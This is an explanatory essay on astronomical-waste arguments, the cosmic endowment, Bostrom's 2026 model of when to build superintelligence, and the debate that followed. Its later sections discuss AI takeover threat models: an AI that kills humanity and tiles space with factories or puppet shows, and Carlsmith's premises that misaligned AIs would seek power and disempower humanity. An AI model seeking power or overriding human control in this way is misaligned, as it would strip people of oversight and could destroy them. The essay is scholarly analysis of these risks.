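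Parts of a civilization this large could not stay in contact with each other. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* calculates that if the civilization expanded at about 26 percent of light speed, half of its final volume would be too far away ever to send a signal home. The total would then include settlements whose fate the home world could never learn.

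### Energy, cold and the upper bound

The 10⁵⁸ figure assumes computers that run on starlight at room temperature. Either assumption could be far too modest. Ord notes that less than 0.1 percent of a star's mass ever leaves it as starlight, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as light. On the other hand, about 98 percent of matter is either dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and nobody knows how to use either.

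Temperature matters much more. By Landauer's principle, a computer at half the temperature can erase twice as many bits with the same energy, and the universe is getting colder. In about 1.4 trillion years the background temperature will level off at roughly 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, because the horizon of an accelerating universe gives off faint radiation. A civilization that saved its energy until then could do about 10³⁰ times as much computing as at today's background temperature. Like Dyson's creatures, it would have to think extremely slowly to stay cold. Ord treats this only as an upper bound, because hardware that works in such cold may be impossible to build.

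Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculated how much information anyone could ever process in one place. Their civilization sends out self-replicating machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam it home. Machines that go more than halfway to the horizon can never get a signal back, so only an eighth of the volume is of any use. The expansion of space also stretches the returning light and weakens it, on average to an eighth of its energy. What arrives is a 64th of the energy in matter within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. At the final temperature each bit costs about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules. The quotient is their limit:

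1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits

At 10²⁷ operations per life, about 10¹²⁰ operations would be enough for about 10⁹³ lives. Krauss and Starkman don't make that conversion, and they point out that nobody yet understands how consciousness relates to the complexity of a computation.

Krauss and Starkman's limit applies to a civilization that collects all its energy in one place. Separate lives don't need to be in the same place, so minds could run wherever the energy is. By Ord's total, the matter in the affectable universe holds about a hundred times the energy that their civilization collects. Moving the matter would use up much of it. In one calculation in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a civilization that gathers mass from across its reachable volume ends up with 35 percent of it.

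### Other civilizations

All of these totals count everything humanity can reach, which is right only if no other civilization claims any of it. Armstrong and Sandberg also calculated how many galaxies could have sent probes to us. Even at half the speed of light, probes from more than 2.5 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out two billion years ago, which makes the Fermi paradox harder to explain.

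On most assumptions about how hard it is for advanced life to evolve, humanity has appeared implausibly early in the history of the universe. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues, proposes that "loud" aliens would account for this. These aliens, called "grabby" in the paper's model, expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy. If they fill space early, any civilization that sees an empty universe has to arise before they reach it. Humanity's expansion would then end wherever it met theirs, reducing the endowment.

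How many galaxies humanity would lose to other expanding civilizations depends on how far away they are. As an illustration, if equally fast neighbors set out at the same time as humanity from two billion light-years away in every direction, the borders would be one billion light-years from here. Humanity would then get a few million galaxies instead of the billions it might have had. Neighbors with a head start would leave it fewer. According to Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, faster ships would help only up to a point if another civilization's domain was already visible when humanity set out.

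Some of the space that looks empty may already be occupied. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without harvesting energy on the scale of whole galaxies, so astronomers would see much less of them than Hanson assumes in his model.

If nearby alien civilizations would settle the same galaxies in our absence and live well there, a total utilitarian also has to subtract the value of their lives from the loss caused by human extinction.

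### How much each assumption matters

The table starts from the estimate of 10⁵⁸ digital lives in *Superintelligence*, with probes launched at 99 percent of light speed and no rivals, then varies the assumptions. Figures are rounded.

| Change | Effect on the total | Lives |
|---|---|---|
| No change | none | 10⁵⁸ |
| Set out a billion years later | 20 percent fewer | 8 × 10⁵⁷ |
| Launch probes at 80 percent of light speed | divide by 5 | 2 × 10⁵⁷ |
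| Launch probes at 50 percent of light speed | divide by 36 | 3 × 10⁵⁶ |
| Rivals start two billion light-years away on all sides | divide by a few thousand | a few times 10⁵⁴ |
| Use Bradbury's less efficient computers | divide by 100,000 | 10⁵³ |
| Never leave the Milky Way | divide by 4 billion | 2 × 10⁴⁸ |
| No digital minds | divide by 10²³ | 10³⁵ |
| Digital minds, but only the sunlight that reaches Earth | divide by 5 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
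| No digital minds and never leave Earth | divide by 10⁴² | 10¹⁶ |
| Wait and compute at 10⁻³⁰ kelvin | multiply by 3 × 10³² | 3 × 10⁹⁰ |

Physicists pay most attention to probe speed and rival civilizations, but these factors affect the estimates least in these examples. A civilization confined to the Milky Way could still have 10⁴⁸ lives if they are digital, far more than biological humans could have across every reachable galaxy. Digital minds that never left Earth would outnumber all the biological people in Earth's future by about 200 billion to one, assuming they could use all the sunlight that strikes the planet for a billion years.

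The size of the total depends most on whether a computer can have experiences that count, which astronomical observation can't settle. For someone who is sure that it can't, the estimate is at most 10³⁵ lives, or somewhat more if space habitats are included. Being unsure lowers the estimate much less. Anyone who gives digital minds a 1 percent chance of counting, and accepts the rest of the calculation, still gets an expected 10⁵⁶ lives.

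### Capacity and expectation

Each of these totals is the number of lives that the resources could support if somebody used them for that. Bostrom calls his figures lower bounds, meaning that an advanced civilization could support at least that many lives. The number of people who will actually live could be far smaller, or zero.

A planet that could support a billion people may have fewer living on it. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) lists the neglect of population dynamics among the errors in such calculations. Ćirković described his formula as giving the maximum number of observers. He thought the actual number would depend on social factors outside his study, and that it might fall drastically with further technological progress, for instance if individual minds merged into a collective one.

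*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) estimates the expected number of future lives, which is an average over possible futures weighted by their probability. Its main estimate is about 10³⁰ lives, or 10²⁸ for someone extremely pessimistic about humanity's chances of spreading through space. The main estimate is more than a billion billion times the 100 billion people who have lived so far, and most of the expected lives are digital. It does not account for whether those lives would be good, or whether living this early in such a long history is a reason to doubt the number.

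Newberry's 10³⁰ is also very hard to reconcile with Bostrom's figures. In the 2013 article, Bostrom gives the 10⁵² digital lives "a mere 1%" chance of being the right capacity, which alone adds 10⁵⁰ to the expected capacity. To get from 10⁵⁰ to 10³⁰, one has to believe either that a civilization able to support that many people would be extraordinarily unlikely to do so or that the true capacity is much smaller.

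## From large totals to putting risk reduction first

Bostrom begins *Astronomical Waste* with an apparent argument for settling space quickly. If each second of delay loses about 10²⁹ possible lives, then settling the supercluster one second sooner would, by this count, do more good than almost any charity. He assumes that these lives would be worth living. He considers this a modest assumption, because people commonly think most present lives are worthwhile, and a civilization able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least tolerable conditions.

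The case for hurry doesn't require utilitarianism. Someone who values friendship, good character and beauty as well as happiness would still count the unused starlight as an enormous loss, as long as they think value adds up across people and across time. Bostrom thinks the argument would still hold even if these conditions were relaxed somewhat.

### Why safety beats speed

He then points out that settlement might never happen. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

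Bostrom doesn't show the working for this figure, but it is short. Suppose the supercluster could support 10³⁸ lives per century and stays usable for a billion years, which is 10⁷ centuries:

whole future: 10³⁸ × 10⁷ = 10⁴⁵ lives

one percentage point of it: 10⁴³ lives

delay that loses as many: 10⁴³ ÷ 10³⁸ = 10⁵ centuries, or 10 million years

The number of lives per century cancels out, so the answer is the same for 10³⁸ lives as for the 10²³ possible with biological humans only. Readers can therefore accept this step without deciding whether digital minds count. Only the length of the future matters. Bostrom can say "over" 10 million years because many stars will shine for much longer than a billion years. At the rate Ord gives for galaxies moving out of reach, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 50 million years. Delay also loses nothing in the futures where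 humanity dies out anyway, so if the chance of survival is only one half, the acceptable delay doubles.

Bostrom says that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four", and that even the slightest effect on the chance of settlement outweighs any effect on its date. The second claim is a little too strong. On the figures above, a year's delay loses a billionth of the future, so an action that brought settlement forward by a year and added one chance in a trillion of extinction would be worth taking. This hardly matters in practice, because few things that speed up technology by a year would change the risk by less than one part in a billion.

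Discounting matters far more. If goods lose 3 percent of their value for each year in the future, the delay worth accepting to reduce existential risk by one percentage point falls from 10 million years to about four months. An economist who discounts welfare at an ordinary rate can therefore accept all of Bostrom's astronomy and still care a great deal about avoiding delay.

### Maxipok and the calculations of 2013

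The practical rule that fits this argument is maxipok, which Bostrom stated in 2002 as maximizing the probability of an "okay outcome", one without existential disaster. He called it a rule of thumb at best, because there are other moral aims, but thought it would help keep people from devoting their limited altruism to "feel-good projects". *Astronomical Waste* makes the stronger claim that a utilitarian can replace the instruction to maximize expected utility with "Minimize existential risk!"

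In 2013 Bostrom returned to the more cautious version and limited it to actions taken out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. He also distinguished maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Nobody can rule out extinction entirely, since a vacuum collapse that began in a distant galaxy could reach us at any moment. The worst case is therefore always imminent extinction, so maximin would advise everyone to enjoy the time left.

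Maxipok is not a rule against technology, because giving up advanced technology for good would itself be an existential catastrophe, of the kind that Bostrom's 2013 article calls permanent stagnation. His 2002 paper recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, such as vaccines ahead of biological weapons. (Maxipok also makes no distinction between a barely acceptable future and a wonderful one, and critics took this up in 2026.)

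The 2013 article puts numbers on the rule. Bostrom starts from his lowest total, 10¹⁶ lives on Earth, and supposes that someone cuts existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point. That is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

This is a hundred million lives, or a hundred times a million, exactly as he says.

His second calculation does not come out so neatly. It starts from 10⁵⁰ expected lives, which is 1 percent of the digital total. The reduction in risk is now one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰:

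10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

Bostrom gives the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is only 10²⁰. Readers who reworked the sum in an online discussion also got 10³⁰ and concluded that he had understated his result by a factor of ten billion. They found no hidden assumption that explained the difference. The printed figure would be correct for 10⁴⁰ expected lives, so the most likely explanation is a mistake in an exponent. The mistake weakens his case and does not change his conclusion. But if an error that large does not affect the conclusion, ordinary checking of the inputs will rarely overturn it.

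From these totals, Bostrom says one might argue that "even the tiniest reduction" in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. This is again true only if the reduction is large enough. It must be more than one in ten million if there are 10¹⁶ future lives, or more than one in 10⁴¹ if there are 10⁵⁰ expected lives.

He adds a less noticed claim, that saving a billion people would matter mainly through its side effects on existential risk, good or bad. On the Earth-only total, this is true if saving them would change the risk by more than one in ten million, which seems likely. Anyone who accepts this claim would have to judge ordinary charities mostly by their effect on existential risk, and almost nobody knows what that effect is.

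### If only living people count

*Astronomical Waste* gives different advice to people with a person-affecting view. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short. A person-affecting utilitarian has very little reason to act for the sake of future generations, because any policy that changes the course of technology also changes who has children with whom, and when. The people born under one policy would mostly not exist under the other, so neither policy makes them better or worse off.

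Bostrom first supposes that nobody now alive will live to benefit from the settlement of space. Extinction is then a disaster of roughly the same order as world poverty, hunger and disease. Someone with this view would have no general reason to put preventing extinction first, and would have to work out where their own efforts would achieve the most.

But he thinks it would be overconfident to rule out that some of us will live that long. Medicine might halt aging within our lifetimes, or a technological singularity might arrive. He would not put the chance of surviving that long below about 1 percent, because technological forecasts have such a poor record. How much people alive today would gain depends on whether additional resources keep improving a person's life. He observes that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means. But future resources might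 provide things money can't buy now, such as far greater mental powers and billions of years of experience. If these don't lose value as they accumulate, even a 1 percent chance of them is worth an astronomical amount to people alive today.

So the stakes can also be astronomical on a person-affecting view, but only for people who live long enough to benefit. Faster technology improves their chances. Bostrom says a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed when they conflict, while a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published the same year, Bostrom (2003) asked how quickly superintelligence should be developed and stressed that its designers must give it human-friendly motivations.

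### The timing model of 2026

Twenty-three years later, he returned to the person-affecting branch and quantified it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people now die every day, and the average person has some 40 years left. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years.

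If launching it now carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, the launch raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

That compares launching now with never launching. Waiting is a third option, since safety research might reduce the risk, but people go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date is equivalent to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to

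(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ is the rate after success (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is 19 percent. That means waiting 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50 percent, or eight months if it starts at 20 percent. Either way, the recommended launch carries nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. Slower progress raises the threshold because waiting achieves less. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the threshold is 69 percent.

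The 1,400-year lifespan drives the 97 percent figure but has little effect on the timing, although some readers suspected it drove both. With a lifespan of a billion years, the wait falls from 9.4 years to 9.1.

Discounting makes a larger difference. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 future years are worth about 33 years now, and 40 are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching then drops from 97 percent to 44 percent. The table gives Bostrom's best waiting times with and without this discount.

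| Yearly fall in risk | 20% starting risk, no discount | 20% starting risk, 3% discount | 50% starting risk, no discount | 50% starting risk, 3% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | never launch |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

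In Bostrom's models, the best launch date moves later if each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. It moves earlier if life after the launch would be much better than life now. Giving more weight to the worst-off also moves it earlier, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the first capable systems exist, when researchers can study those systems directly. The best policy in his models is therefore often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

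He says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A badly designed pause, for instance, might drive the work into secret or military programs. He also leaves out the question that *Astronomical Waste* was about. In a note to the version he posted on LessWrong, he says he had planned to analyze timing from the impersonal perspective too, but left that for future work "which might never get done".

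### The replies

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his view of AI, was appalled. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) calls the restriction to living people "a kind of deniability clause". He argues that it lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions as results of a calculation, even though Bostrom chose which calculation to publish now and which to put off. Häggström also argues that most people's preferences are nothing like those in the model. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence.

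The charge of deniability is only partly fair. Bostrom states the restriction in his title and abstract, and philosophers normally work out what follows from a single moral view. But his conclusion says without qualification that surgery is the right analogy, which depends on the restriction, since a patient's children survive a failed operation. Häggström does not defend the older argument either. In a 2016 book he wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking Bostrom's 2013 claim about a millionth of a percentage point literally, and he now says the same of the new paper.

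Readers on LessWrong raised several of the same points. Jan Kulveit objected that people want things a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, thought the choice of moral view settled the answer in advance, and that by the same reasoning every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible mixed view. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people (this is probably true of their budgets). Habryka replied that almost any politician would still call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily to the end, which is hard to explain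 on a strictly person-affecting view.

Another reader tested how much the result depends on strict indifference to future generations. He recomputed the model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from 19 percent to about 6. In every case he tried, the wait came to at least four years. (He also found an error in Bostrom's table: with a 95 percent starting risk falling by 1 percent a year, the wait should be 31.4 years, not 14.3. The paper's own formula confirms this.)

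The same reader pointed to a footnote where Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simple model gives the same result for a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as for a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Most people would find the second option monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first one worse, because it probably leaves nobody to have descendants. Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars rests on the same difference. Bostrom replied that he meant the simple model to show only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He also thought that killing people by lottery might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers matched.

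Two further objections accept the focus on living people. One is that an AI obedient to a few powerful owners might do worse things to everyone else than kill them. In Bostrom's models, death is the worst outcome, and including worse ones would lower the risk worth taking. The other objection is that cryonics or research on aging might save the living without the gamble on AI. Bostrom agrees that progress in either would justify waiting longer, but he sees large social obstacles to cryonics and slow technical progress on aging. He says that if people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively, even the person-affecting view would favor a much slower and more cautious pace.

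### What a year of waiting costs

Bostrom has not published the impersonal version of his model, but it is easy to build a rough one from the same parts. The main change is in the loss from waiting a year. For people who care only about their own survival, a year's wait adds about a 1 in 40 chance of dying before the benefits arrive. For a total utilitarian, the loss is about a billionth of the future, plus the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime.

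If the risk again starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and there are no other dangers, a total utilitarian would wait about 160 years, until the risk was around one in a hundred million. If other causes carry a 0.1 percent chance of existential catastrophe each year, and a successful superintelligence would end those dangers for good, the best wait is 29 years, with a risk at launch of just under 1 percent. On the person-affecting view, the best wait was eight months, with a risk at launch of 19 percent. By the measure used in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth at least 10 million years of delay to a total utilitarian if delay brings no other dangers, but only about five months to someone maximizing the life expectancy of people now alive.

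The choice between haste and caution therefore depends on whether it is a loss when people who could have existed never do. Someone need not fully accept that it is to favor caution. Giving future generations a tenth of the weight in the bargain, roughly as the LessWrong reader's 10 percent sacrifice does, is enough to justify waiting years rather than the months that are optimal in Bostrom's model.

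A total utilitarian still has reason to limit caution, because a pause might never end. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (November 30, 2026), wolajacy argues that a pause now would break the momentum of investment in AI, that restarting would be hard, and that never building superintelligence is worse than a moderate existential risk. This argument is compatible with maxipok, which counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. If stagnation would lose nearly everything, a pause that cut the risk from AI by five percentage points but added six points to the chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence would do net harm. One of Bostrom's commenters thought that no such block would last, because civilization would rebuild after a collapse and even a totalitarian regime would eventually fall. If so, concern for the far future is no reason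 to hurry. Two people who both want to maximize the chance of an okay outcome can disagree about this, and population ethics can't settle their disagreement.

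## Why the argument came to point at AI

The arithmetic of *Astronomical Waste* applies to any existential risk. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth the same whether the threat is an asteroid or a plague. Yet by 2014 the argument's best-known supporters talked mostly about AI. They thought an AI disaster was fairly likely, and they saw two ways in which AI differed from a threat like an asteroid. They expected humanity's descendants to reach the stars through superintelligence, and they thought the goals of the first superintelligence might determine how the whole endowment was used.

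### From building AI to choosing its goals

In his 1996 essay, Yudkowsky treated superintelligence as something to reach quickly. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit he founded in 2000 with supporters Brian and Sabine Atkins, at first did the same. He soon began to worry more about how to design it. In *Creating Friendly AI*, which the institute published in 2001, he proposed an AI that treats its programmers' description of its goal as a rough approximation and corrects that description much as it would correct a mistaken belief. By 2004 he was asking whose wishes such a machine should carry out, because the answer might bind everyone who came later.

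Bostrom's 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* forecast that superintelligence would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. His 2003 essay on the ethics of advanced AI focused more on the goals such an AI would have. In one example, an AI told to make paperclips turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Those factories would use up the same stars that *Astronomical Waste*, published the same year, counted as able to support human lives.

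The 2003 essay also repeats Bostrom's earlier advice to develop superintelligence before nanotechnology. Suppose, for illustration, that each carries a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity, and that a friendly superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, so its chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. If superintelligence comes first, the chance is 80 percent. On this reasoning, work that makes AI safe also protects against dangers unrelated to AI.

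*Superintelligence* (2014) connected AI to the cosmic endowment. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might get so far ahead that nobody could oppose it, and that it would then shape the future to fit its goals. He estimated that the reachable universe could support 10⁵⁸ lives. If the happiness of each life were one tear of joy, he wrote, the tears would fill the oceans every second for 10²³ years. He added that we had better make sure they really are tears of joy. In the book's last sentence, he named reducing existential risk and reaching "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment" as humanity's principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal and secular perspective.

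Deflecting an asteroid raises the chance that humanity survives but leaves open what people do with the future. Choosing the goals of a superintelligence might change both the chance of survival and the value of what follows.

In January 2014 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and a funder who didn't share this way of ranking problems, discussed strategy with Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) summarizes the meeting. About half of Karnofsky's brief investigations of possible causes had been into global catastrophes. In the transcript, *Conversation on existential risk* (2014), Muehlhauser tells him that these were the ones that "knowably don't matter", given where most of the value lies. A disaster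 that kills a billion people but leaves civilization able to recover would reduce the value of the far future very little. But "knowably" is too strong, because by Bostrom's reasoning such a disaster could matter enormously through its side effects on existential risk. Two years later Karnofsky made AI risk a priority at Open Philanthropy, which became the field's largest funder.

### Anna Salamon's estimate

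Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, gave the opening and closing talks at its 2009 Singularity Summit. According to Wood (2009), in *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, her opening talk compared intelligence to Archimedes' lever and asked the audience to imagine minds as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a goldfish's. In the closing talk, she estimated the value of work on the problem. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a forum post by someone who watched that talk, lists her four probabilities.

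| Input | Probability |
|---|---|
| Humanity builds AI before something else destroys it | 80% |
| AI without safeguards kills everyone | 80% |
| People manage to create safeguards | 40% |
| Current work is what saves us | 30% |

Multiplied together, the estimates give a 7.7 percent chance that the work then under way would save humanity, which Salamon gave as about 7 percent. A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) mistook this for the chance that the world would end. At 7 percent, with 7 billion people alive, the expected benefit is about 490 million lives.

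Salamon then divided by the cost. A reader commenting on a 2011 Singularity Institute fundraising post quoted her as saying that $100 of funding, or half a day of someone's time, would save "something like 800 lives". That is eight lives per dollar, which implies a total cost of about $60 million, or some 1,200 years of work at $50,000 a year. A dollar would then buy roughly one chance in a billion of preventing extinction. A small institute spending $500,000 in a year would buy about one chance in 2,000, which makes the claim sound less outlandish.

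The 30 percent is the weakest input, because estimating it requires knowing how hard the problem is and whether the people then working on it had the right approach. The next table varies this figure and keeps everything else fixed.

| Chance that current work is what saves us | Lives per $100 | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 800 | $0.13 |
| 3% | 80 | $1.25 |
| 0.3% | 8 | $12.50 |
| 0.03% | 0.8 | $125 |
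| 0.001% | 0.03 | $3,750 |

Even if the figure were about 30,000 times too high, the work would still save as many lives per dollar as malaria nets, which Greaves and MacAskill assume save one life per $4,000. This comparison counts only people alive in 2009. Adding even Greaves and MacAskill's lowest total for future lives would multiply every benefit in the table by about 14,000.

Later events suggest that two of the inputs were too optimistic. Open Philanthropy alone went on to spend several times $60 million on AI safety, and the problem remains unsolved. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time, and shifted its effort toward persuading governments to halt the most advanced AI development. If the work costs $6 billion in total and has a 1 percent chance of making the difference, saving a life costs about $335, which is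 still cheap but about 2,700 times Salamon's figure.

A larger problem is that the last input could be negative. The forum post said AI might turn out to be "clean", with behavior that people could prove in advance, or "messy", built partly by experiment. It raised the concern that the institute, by focusing on clean designs and discouraging everything else, would leave nobody working to make messy AI safe. The systems that arrived, trained on huge amounts of data, are much closer to the messy case. If work has a 3 percent chance of saving us and a 2.9 percent chance of dooming us, the net benefit is only 0.1 percentage points. If the two figures are reversed, the work does net harm, and a bigger future increases that harm.

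Salamon told her audience not to trust the calculation too much, but also said that the bargain seemed robust and that a slower arrival of AI might reduce it by a factor of ten. She later withdrew the claim of robustness, though she still thought donations did a great deal of good. A more recent attempt, *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, estimates that one additional early-career researcher is worth a few million dollars a year in donations to GiveWell's charities. Its author considers the inputs very conservative, but endorses the post only as a demonstration of what follows from skeptical assumptions about AI and advises readers to enter their own numbers.

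### How AI ranks among the risks

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) made the ranking of AI above other dangers widely known. He put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. He estimated the risk from AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, from nuclear war at one in a thousand and from asteroids at one in a million. These were his personal judgments, and later estimates vary widely.

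- In a forecasting tournament held in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Forecasters with strong records on other questions gave 0.38 percent.
- In a 2023 survey of nearly 2,800 AI researchers, the median answer was 5 percent for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.
- In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting of leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25 percent, and a mean of 34, for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 from any cause.

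The last group is the least useful as evidence about the size of the risk, since many of its members took up this work because they already thought the risk was high.

Ord's ranking also explains less of the case for AI work than it seems to. He estimates that AI is three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, but in Greaves and MacAskill's table, $100 spent on AI does 5,000 times as much good as $100 spent on pandemics. If Ord is roughly right about the risks, most of that gap has to come from assumptions about how much a given amount of spending reduces each risk, and the evidence for those assumptions is even weaker.

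### If machines settle the stars instead

Unlike an asteroid, an AI that killed everyone might go on to settle other star systems. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy, argues that human extinction caused by AI would therefore not be an astronomical loss.

Barnett says the deaths of eight billion people, probably including his own, would be a devastating tragedy. But the argument from astronomical waste requires the loss of every valuable civilization that might have come from Earth, and in this case a civilization of AIs would carry on. A utilitarian who counts welfare wherever it occurs must count the AIs' welfare too. Barnett concludes that preventing extinction shouldn't automatically outweigh everything else, and that faster AI could be worth a slightly higher risk if it brought medical advances that saved people now alive. He suspects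 that advocates of a pause who reject this reasoning are attached to humans in particular, even if they say they value welfare impartially.

This can be tested with the formula for catastrophes that leave something behind. Preventing one is worth d × (V − R), where R is the value of what remains. Suppose an AI civilization would be 99 percent as good as ours. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, the missing 1 percent is equivalent to 10²² lives, which is still astronomical. In their table, $100 spent on preventing a takeover does at least as much good as $100 spent on pandemics unless an AI civilization would be more than 99.98 percent as good as ours. Barnett therefore needs the two futures to be almost exactly as good as each other in expectation, and showing that AIs would have lives worth living isn't enough. If the AI future would be noticeably better, a total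 utilitarian would have an astronomical reason to welcome the takeover, and Barnett doesn't want that conclusion either.

The most defensible form of his view is that perhaps nobody can say which future would be better, so the expected difference is close to zero. It gets some support from the possibility that people might use most of the endowment for things of little moral value, which would make V much smaller than the capacity estimates suggest.

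Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, think the AI future would be far worse. They reply to this kind of argument in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they care about minds of every kind, including minds that run on transistors and have alien values. They want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, but they think one built in a hurry might not be conscious, and that a conscious one would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. It would also take resources that any other civilization, including an alien one, could have used.

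Soares illustrates this with a parable. An AI kills everyone, pulls stars apart and builds galaxies full of puppet shows, in which vaguely human figures act out patterns that satisfy drives left over from its training. The shows are extremely complex and no two are alike. Nobody watches them, because the AI never had feelings and long ago replaced itself with unfeeling probes. *Unpicking Extinction* quotes a similar point Bostrom made in 2014, in which he describes an "uninhabited society" with advanced technology and elaborate structures but no conscious beings.

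That post also describes the opposite view held by some "effective accelerationists", who want technology to advance as fast as possible. They say unconscious intelligences would lose out to conscious ones, for thermodynamic and evolutionary reasons. The post finds little support for this, and it is hard to see why consciousness would help a probe mine an asteroid.

Whether an AI civilization would be conscious is therefore unknown, but its aims are easier to reason about, and they pose a problem for Barnett's argument under any theory of consciousness. The AIs that matter to his argument are the ones that killed eight billion people, or let them die, to get what they wanted, so they would be unusually callous among AIs. They might still treat each other well. Human conquerors often did, and their descendants built societies that most people think worth having. But an AI that cared much about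 the welfare of other minds would have had a strong reason to leave humanity alive, since one planet is a trivial part of the endowment. This makes optimism about the successors of a violent takeover hard to justify, though it doesn't rule out optimism about a gradual and voluntary handover.

### Thorstad on power-seeking

Yudkowsky and Soares support their view partly by saying that most possible minds would not value a diverse universe. But developers don't pick at random from all possible minds. David Thorstad, whose criticism of population estimates came up earlier, objects to the same kind of reasoning about AI takeover. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he examines the claim that AIs with very different goals would all seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

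Thorstad criticizes an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that has six premises: (1) powerful AI agents will be possible by 2070; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive; (4) some misaligned ones will seek power over humans; (5) this will grow until all of humanity is disempowered; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. Barnett in effect denies the last premise. Thorstad concentrates on the third and fourth, which he thinks rely on a much stronger claim about power than anyone has established. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values too. To support Carlsmith's conclusion, one has to show that AIs would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity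 to get it.

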